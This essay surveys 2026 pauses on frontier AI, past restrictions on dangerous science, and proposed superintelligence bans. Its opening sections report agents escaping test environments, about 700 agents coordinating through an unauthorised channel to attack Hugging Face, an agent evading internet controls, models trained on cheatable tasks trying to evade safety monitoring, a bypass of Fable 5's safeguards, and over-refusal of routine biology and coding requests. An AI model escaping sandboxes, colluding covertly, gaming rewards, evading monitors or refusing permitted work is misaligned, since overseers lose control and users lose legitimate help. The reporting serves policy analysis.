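OpenAI gave different groups of users different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that the model met its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI released a public version on 3 September but kept the advanced security features for a small group of testers. A programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. When testers tried to trick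 the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters were supposed to catch what the model did not refuse.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no direct connection to security and some in which an agent runs for a long time. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business has connected its own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI expected these interruptions to happen occasionally but did not say how often.

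### The export order against Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to disable both models for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check each customer's citizenship. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

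The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that researchers at Amazon had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one specific case and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could give similar help.

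On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", in the company's words (Fortune, 2026), but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them.

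A rule aimed at one danger had therefore removed a general product. Lawyers and accountants who had never asked Fable 5 about security lost it too, and had to go back to Opus 4.8 or switch to a competitor. If Fable 5's filters mostly worked, the order took a generation of general ability away from every customer to close one gap in a filter. The government then restored the model that had fewer safeguards first. This is understandable, because officials can vet a few defenders much more easily than they can vet the public.

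Anthropic eventually adopted a narrower solution, adding safeguards that block some security questions and pass them to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 was refusing basic questions about biology and restricting more coding tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would go to the weaker model, and said it would try to distinguish misuse from legitimate requests more accurately. The new safeguards restricted each customer much less than the order had, but they had no end date.

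It is hard to generalise from this order to a carefully drafted law. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Kahn reports that some observers saw the order as punishment. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that the politics behind the reversal are still unclear. A better law might have given Anthropic a deadline to repair the filter while Fable 5 stayed on sale.

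### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

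OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (RL) of its newest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued.

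On 7 August OpenAI also put tighter limits on Astra. The model was not involved in the attack, but early tests suggested it might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading company committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. OpenAI still released Astra less than four weeks later.

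OpenAI said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If that overhead lasts, it could cost more over a year than a two-week pause.

The most useful figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In the week after the August limits, the number of the company's chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that for every 100 chips on Astra before the limits, there were about 293 on other models. Astra lost 59 and the others gained 50, so the total fell from 393 to 384, or by about 2 per cent.

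We would expect this if researchers could easily move to other projects. Such a restriction causes little collateral loss, but it may not slow general progress much either. If the danger comes from general progress, moving the chips to another model could defeat the restriction's purpose. However, the figures cover only one week of one kind of training, and the new experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

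Earlier, on 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that much of its training relied on, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. Computing power for reinforcement learning then fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work around the new controls. Researchers could switch from Astra to another model, but they had no immediate replacement for the shared service. A regulator who wanted to slow research would therefore slow it more by restricting shared infrastructure than by restricting a single model, but would also disrupt more harmless work.

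### Anthropic's faulty training environments

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. After reporting them in July, Anthropic paused outside testers' hacking evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks with a way to score them). By 31 August the hacking evaluations and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting human review or better monitoring software.

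A bigger interruption had come in April, before any of these incidents. Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. For about a month, it froze all changes to the environments it used to train its products. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and put those back only after repairing them. In a separate security effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Customers lost those features or had to wait for them, although Anthropic still released Fable 5 in June.

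The company also tested how faulty environments affect a model by deliberately training one on 80 real environments where it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

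The experiment suggests that some of the danger of losing control comes from particular training tasks, which a developer can find and repair. A task that can be passed only by cheating probably teaches a model little that customers want, so developers would lose little beyond engineers' time by repairing it. But the repairs make a model less likely to attack other systems, not less able to. Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of such behaviour, and the July disclosures came after its April clean-up. It admits that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty environments. The experiment also used an unusually high concentration of bad tasks, so it can't show how much harm a few of them do in ordinary training.

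### OpenAI's wider pause in September

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around the controls on its internet access. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report from a Beijing business newspaper, states that the agent contacted an outside chatbot while working on an information-retrieval task. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused internal training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service for business customers continued as normal.

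That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose that it had resumed until 23 October. The company said the pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws before it resumed training. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from an earlier review and said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to those.

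The September pause stopped more of OpenAI's research than the August one, but customers would hardly have noticed it because they were using models that OpenAI had already trained, which a pause in training doesn't affect.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models released after it

OpenAI also decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests. Exame also reports that OpenAI later called the decision a postponement that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria.

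OpenAI still released the rest of the model family. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller and faster model that it presented as a significant improvement on GPT-5.6 Terra (Willison, 2026). On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use, so customers waited about seven weeks after the September decision for another Astra model.

OpenAI objected to the model's behaviour, and a similarly named model passed soon afterwards. This suggests that a company can reject one unsafe model without abandoning the methods that produced it. OpenAI may have accepted a less capable model in exchange for better behaviour, but we would need to compare the abilities of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to find out. Shelving a model protects only against its use by the public. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risk, and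 the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI.

### Anthropic's delay to its next model

In November Anthropic delayed an earlier stage of development, the pretraining of its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put this off by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends.

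Smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expected them to recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The company was also moving well over 100 employees to safety and security work, so the delay took up staff as well as time. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

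Outsiders can't easily check that Anthropic lost six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, and a reader replied that the company might just have finished pretraining other models and was about to spend the time on later training anyway. Tech Trenches similarly objects that nobody outside saw the original date. But it adds that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. That makes a real delay likely, though it doesn't show how much work the company lost.

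### Why short pauses reveal little about a lasting halt

A company can pause training for weeks and still release new products because it has other models nearly ready. 刘 (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that during OpenAI's August pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon but thought the pause would affect later ones. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, weeks after pausing some of its training environments.

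Suppose, with made-up figures, that a company takes nine months to get from the start of pretraining to a finished product, and starts a new model every three months. If it begins no new pretraining runs, it can still release a model every three months for most of a year, because those models are already under way. Someone who looked only at its products after six weeks would conclude that the halt had no effect. After nine months it would have no new base models to release, and all further progress would have to come from additional training or better software for the old ones.

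A permanent limit on every model above some level of ability would also make it harder for researchers to keep switching to other work. Researchers who lose access to one model for a week can catch up on experiments with another, but under such a limit they would have fewer useful alternatives. METR measured faster progress at Anthropic, which suggests that the summer pauses did not slow the company much. That is weak evidence about a halt long enough to affect models the company had not yet begun to train.

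## How other sciences restricted a dangerous branch

The AI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but governments and scientists have restricted parts of physics and biology for decades. Whether a restriction lasted has depended partly on features of the technology, and political scientists have tried to work out which ones.

### Why some technologies are easier to limit

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why countries have agreed to limit some military technologies and not others. Nearly all of these technologies also have civilian uses, so dual use alone can't explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe explain it with two variables.

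*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the two uses require different development work, where people deploy the equipment, and how quickly they could convert it to the other use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but many military drones look like civilian ones. When the uses look alike, a treaty needs closer inspection to catch violations.

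*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones may also learn the weak points of other military drones, or a company's trade secrets. Governments are therefore less willing to admit inspectors when a technology has many uses.

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects for a treaty (long-range missiles after 1970) | Possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) |
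| **Many uses** | Possible with spy satellites or limited inspection (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. But the theory predicts only "modest" prospects for two of the four combinations, so a treaty and a failed negotiation can both count as support, which makes the result less impressive. The theory makes a firmer prediction for the dead zone. Of the five technologies there, only biological weapons have a treaty, and it has no system for checking compliance.

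A technology can also become easier or harder to limit over time. The US and the Soviet Union tried and failed to freeze missile numbers in the 1960s, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had become larger, so the Americans could tell them apart and stopped asking for inspections. Space weapons became harder to limit once spacecraft could dock with satellites to repair them, because the same spacecraft could also sabotage them. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

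Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both sectors will use AI everywhere. They suggest regulating what countries do with AI instead of what they build, though they concede that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. But their prediction goes beyond their data, which leave out technologies that only support weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. They describe AI as such an enabling technology. They also treat AI as one thing, although a training run on tens of thousands of chips is much easier to find than a program on a laptop.

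### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is also needed to make reactor fuel. Both require a higher share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, than natural uranium contains. Natural uranium has about 7 such atoms in every 1,000, while reactors typically need about 4 per cent and bombs about 90 per cent. If an enrichment plant starts with 1,000 atoms and loses no uranium-235, it has to remove about 825 other atoms to reach 4 per cent, but only another 167 to reach roughly 90 per cent.

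The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 banned nuclear weapons for members that did not already have them, but allowed these countries to enrich uranium if international inspectors could check the plants. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments accepted such close inspection because inspecting nuclear plants reveals little about the rest of a country's economy or army. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but not from other industries. They also saw that inspections would reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

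The boundary has held imperfectly. Iraq secretly pursued a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered the full programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Still, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy warned in 1963 might have them in the 1970s.

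Like uranium enrichment, a very large AI training run needs rare, expensive equipment in a few places, so some draft AI treaties would have inspectors monitor chips. But inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and they have no comparable way to measure what a model can do. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, whereas an audit can detect missing uranium. AI inspections would also reveal far more confidential information. Anthropic redacted key evidence even from METR, which it had invited in, and a rival government's inspectors would presumably meet more resistance.

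### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses would escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including giving bacteria new toxin genes and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Other work in molecular biology continued.

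At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the experiments under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. For riskier work they would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

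Scientists seem to have mostly observed the pause, but it lasted only months, and the rules that followed delayed useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-security laboratory in Britain to comply with the rules. The young company Genentech largely avoided the restrictions by building the gene from chemicals, and it produced human insulin first.

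Asilomar succeeded even though, by Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, biotechnology has been in the dead zone since 1953. Its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda and tried to prevent accidents among colleagues who had little reason to cheat. Those colleagues had to describe in their grant applications which DNA they would put into which organism. Reviewers could therefore sort the experiments by reading the applications, although the laboratories looked the same.

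AI companies' safeguards are also meant to increase with risk. But a company can't predict exactly what a model will be able to do from its training plan, and investors and customers are waiting for the result. The biologists paused before there was an industry to object. They probably also overestimated the danger, so their experience can't show whether a similar arrangement would hold if the danger were real.

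### Gain-of-function research

Some virologists make viruses more dangerous to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air between mammals. Scientists could still study natural strains. The pause stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

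The boundary was hard to apply because it depended on a forecast. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover an American-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, because officials did not expect the hybrids to be more dangerous to people. One hybrid later made mice sicker than the original virus did. It was too different from the COVID-19 virus to have been its source, but critics still argue that the pause should have applied. A rule based on scientists' aims would have the same weakness. In 2001, Australian researchers who had been trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated mice.

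The US government replaced its rules again in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent, instead of relying mainly on a list of pathogens. It covers research that aims at certain harmful results, achieves them or has a substantial risk of doing so. Less clear cases can still get funding after independent review. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes this flexibility because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. But institutions must now assess all their life-science projects, including the harmless majority. Purely computational work mostly remains exempt, so the policy would not provide the controls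 on biological data that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

Of the four cases, this one most resembles AI. In both fields, researchers use the same methods for harmless and dangerous work, and may not know which they have done until they see the result. A list of forbidden training tasks would miss new dangers, while a rule about expected abilities would require every developer to forecast what its models will be able to do. But the US government could stop much of this virus research by withholding grants, and it has no such control over AI companies that pay for their own research.

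### Mirror life

Most molecules in living things have a handedness. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can make mirror-image versions, which last longer in the body because enzymes can't easily break them down. A bacterium made entirely of mirror molecules might also escape immune systems, predators and most antibiotics. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one unless new evidence showed that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had considered creating one a long-term goal.

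Their proposal would stop mirror organisms but allow mirror molecules, including an existing drug for dialysis patients. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits in a living mirror cell. The cell's main use would be making mirror molecules, and ordinary chemistry could probably supply enough of those. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a branch that scientists could give up with almost no loss.

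How much useful research scientists give up depends on how early they stop. WHO notes that some would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. It could help chemists produce mirror drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The Straits Times reports that scientists still disagree about where to stop.

By autumn 2026 there was no binding global ban on creating mirror organisms. A UNESCO ethics committee had called for a moratorium, and a footnote in the US policy of July 2026 extended its funding ban to their creation. Many of the restrictions did not cover privately funded work. In Britain, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror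 Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the US to start early on laws and treaties because they take so long.

The boundary has held so far, but nobody has yet had the capability to cross it. WHO estimated in February 2026 that this capability was at least a decade away. In March, UN scientific advisers found that it was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic mirror parts, according to BBC Science Focus.

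A ban on superintelligence would similarly forbid something that doesn't exist yet while allowing earlier steps. But according to WHO, ordinary bacteria can't evolve into mirror bacteria, so a scientist would have to make one deliberately. AI developers can produce a dangerous ability without intending to, as Anthropic says it did with Mythos Preview's hacking. Mirror bacteria also have almost no buyers, whereas every improvement in a general model is worth money.

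### Declining valuable technology, and separating knowledge

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers' forecasts, argues that restraint is possible despite economic pressure. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), she lists technologies that people have slowed or declined out of caution or ethical concern, even though she guesses they have substantial value. They include nuclear energy, human cloning and genetic changes to babies. Countries have mostly avoided the last two without a formal agreement, although in her view such technologies could make them more competitive. Grace adds that progress can stall without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

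Grace's examples are good evidence against the claim that societies always build whatever is profitable, but much weaker evidence that restraint does little harm. One example is a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A kills about 500,000 people a year, and the ban may have delayed a vaccine that many of them needed. Nuclear energy is also a poor example of a separable branch, because some countries gave up reactors while others kept both reactors and bombs.

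The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that the useful parts of deep knowledge can be separated from the dangerous ones. He calls deep understanding of reality "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors, new materials and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and he argues that people could not have had the benefits without the danger. He expects a very powerful truth-seeking AI to discover harmful truths alongside useful ones.

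The nuclear treaty suggests a limit to Nielsen's argument. It controlled uranium and plutonium but not physics, because someone who understands a bomb still can't build one without those materials. The argument is therefore strongest where knowledge and a computer are enough to cause harm, as in hacking. It is weaker for biological weapons, which also require materials and laboratory work. The filtering experiments are also some evidence against the argument, but only for small models, and Nielsen is writing about far more capable ones.

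### How much four cases can prove

Even if all four restrictions had clearly worked, they would be limited evidence that the next one would. If restrictions succeed half the time, four chosen at random will all succeed about 6 per cent of the time. These four were also not chosen at random. People remember Asilomar because scientists agreed, while a proposed pause that everyone ignored may leave little record. Grace's list has the same problem, since she was looking for examples of restraint and did not count the valuable technologies that people pursued despite warnings. Vaynman and Volpe avoided this by examining every weapon technology that met their criteria, but they studied agreements between countries and did not measure how much each agreement reduced civilian work.

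Nobody can know what would have happened without these restrictions. The number of countries with nuclear weapons might have stayed low even without a treaty, because bombs are expensive and many countries had allies to protect them. Accidents with recombinant DNA might have been just as rare under looser rules.

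## What proposed bans prohibit and what they leave permitted

Legislators who want to ban dangerous AI must define it in terms that developers can follow and courts can apply. This is harder than what faced the scientists who warned about mirror life, who could name exactly what nobody should make. In September 2026, lawmakers in the US and Britain each introduced a bill that attempts such a definition.

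### The two bills and their prospects

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Besides the pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written its rules, the bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The Los Angeles Times reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But Republicans control Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill was introduced that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill has not left committee. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends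 in January 2027.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. Sobel is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules, but he introduced the bill without the government's support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers will not support this one but are exploring narrower measures on national security.

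These bills and several older proposals restrict an outcome, a property of the system, the computing power used to train it, or research, and most combine at least two of these. Each type of restriction assumes that developers can separate a different thing from mainstream machine learning.

### Banning an outcome

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't depend on how broad the system's abilities are. A narrow hacking program that could disable the army's communications might therefore count as superintelligence, while a program that could prove any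 theorem but do nothing else would be legal.

The second half of the US definition is also about an outcome. It covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, even if it is poor at other things.

A ban on an outcome assumes that developers can make very useful AI that could not defeat a government, and that they can tell beforehand whether the AI they are making could defeat one. The second assumption is weaker because nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a state. AISI could not even establish how Mythos Preview would perform against one well-defended network.

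ControlAI's draft therefore restricts four "precursor skills" meant to show that a system is getting close: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it independently, meaning that people contribute little more than access or resources, or just carry out the system's instructions. The draft is thus partly a rule about autonomy, since a model that explains to a hacker how to break into a bank would not qualify, but an agent that breaks in by itself would.

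The last two skills overlap with work that customers want. An agent that runs an online shop well enough to pay its own suppliers may be acquiring money in the bill's sense. High-risk technology includes vehicles and robots that could cause physical harm, so an AI that can design a delivery van without help might qualify if a court thought the van posed a substantial risk to public safety.

A minister would write regulations to keep these skills from improving. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills during training, and watch for harmless abilities that could improve the dangerous ones through "shared techniques, knowledge representations, or underlying competencies". The drafters recognise here that a dangerous skill can come from ordinary training, as skill at finding software flaws seems to. The minister would also have to give Parliament evidence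 that each precaution works and that together they restrict no more than the danger requires, and review that evidence at least every six months. In these reviews, the minister could consider the finding that data filtering works much better for biology than for hacking.

The criminal offences would be harder for an ordinary developer to avoid. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops superintelligence, or helps to do so, could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a developer's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court would presume a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had ignored the risk or taken it unreasonably.

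Moonshot AI filtered out hacking material when developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, roughly as the bill calls for, but the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Had the company done this work in Britain, the improvement could have triggered the presumption despite the precautions. The bill protects people who could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to and who took all reasonable steps to avoid it. It also promises a scheme that would let developers report accidental results without fear of prosecution. These protections would matter a great deal, since evidence from released models suggests that accidental improvements in hacking ability are common.

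### Banning a property

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban on AI that would far outperform every human at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it, a condition quoted in a 2026 bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The statement assumes that the danger starts well above the level of today's models, so ordinary development can continue until then. The ban would therefore impose almost no burden now, but it would do nothing about less capable models that can help with cyberattacks or weapons.

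Unlike the signatories of the public declaration, Sanders and Casar needed a test that a court could apply, and they changed theirs within three weeks. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the definition required a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The first version would arguably have banned general models already on sale, because they equal people in many subjects.

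The narrower version still does not specify which humans to compare the system with. If a court chose ten domains, and a model beat the average adult in eight of them but the best experts in only three, the model would be superintelligent by the first comparison but not by the second. The choice of domains also matters, because counting each branch of mathematics separately would give more weight to a subject in which models are already very strong.

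The US bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three abilities as grounds for a ban: giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) instead reports that the bill's summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. The difference matters because any chatbot can write a convincing lie and many coding agents can edit the software they run on, so a literal ban on either ability could remove much of what companies sell today. If these are only warning signs, the department could inspect such products more closely and leave them on sale.

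Under the bill, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This assumes that developers can remove them, but the unlearning experiments give little reason to think they can. Removing only the ability to carry out unauthorised attacks is even harder, because authorisation depends on the computer owner's consent, and a model that can carry out an authorised security test has the skill to carry out a crime.

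Aguirre's rule would put the tightest restrictions on systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and allow much more freedom to systems that lack at least one of the three. A program that predicts protein shapes can be extremely capable in its subject, but it is neither general nor autonomous. A self-driving car is autonomous, but only at driving. A chatbot that only answers questions may be general and intelligent without being autonomous. The rule leaves room for a lot of useful AI, and it doesn't require anyone to remove a particular piece of knowledge.

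The rule depends on developers being able to leave out one of the three and on it staying out, but customers can often add autonomy themselves. The rule would also cost companies more now that they sell agents than when most chatbots only answered questions.

### Whether a ban needs an agreed definition

Some critics object that superintelligence can't be banned because nobody agrees on what it is, and proposed definitions do differ. The definition in S.2938, a 2025 Senate bill, includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance, according to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation. The Sanders–Casar definition doesn't require autonomy. Under the definition in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system would have to be able to compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

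Because of these differences, the two texts would classify some systems differently. A system that beats human experts in most subjects but only answers written questions from a few scientists in a sealed building would be superintelligence under the US bill. Under ControlAI's draft it might not be, unless it could get the scientists to act against the government on its behalf.

A law can define its own terms before everyone agrees on them, and courts often apply inexact standards. In Britain, a person commits dangerous driving if their driving falls far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. ControlAI's draft uses a similar test for recklessness, based on what a reasonable person with the same expertise would have done.

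The comparison with driving is limited because drivers have had decades of court cases to learn from, and most of them know when they are driving dangerously. AI developers would have no earlier cases and could face life in prison, so a sensible company would avoid any work that came close to being illegal. It might abandon a legal coding product because it couldn't be sure a court would agree that the product was legal. An unclear definition therefore deters more work than the ban prohibits, even if prosecutors never bring a case.

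The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants action on superintelligence, declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban. According to Roll Call, its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

### Limiting computing power

Setting a numerical threshold avoids most of these arguments, because developers can count the operations in a training run. According to Stan, the US pause would start at 10^25 operations, and the ban in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would start at 10^24. Aguirre has proposed a limit of 10^27. S.2938 defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. ControlAI's draft sets no limit, but it would require the largest suppliers of AI computing power to record who uses it, how much they use and for what purpose.

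Meta's Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from 2024, shows what the numbers mean in practice. Meta trained the models on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter for each token, the totals are:

- 8 billion parameters: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23
- 405 billion parameters: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

The draft treaty would have required monitoring for the small model and banned the large one. The US pause would have stopped only the large one, and Aguirre's limit would have allowed both. But the large Llama model is well behind the leading models of 2026, so the pause would stop developers from training almost any new model meant to compete with them.

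All these limits are based on the assumption that smaller models are enough for ordinary purposes, which becomes more plausible as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate the treaty's drafters cite, then in about two years and one month developers limited to 10^25 operations could match what 10^26 achieves today, though the dangerous abilities would probably return as well.

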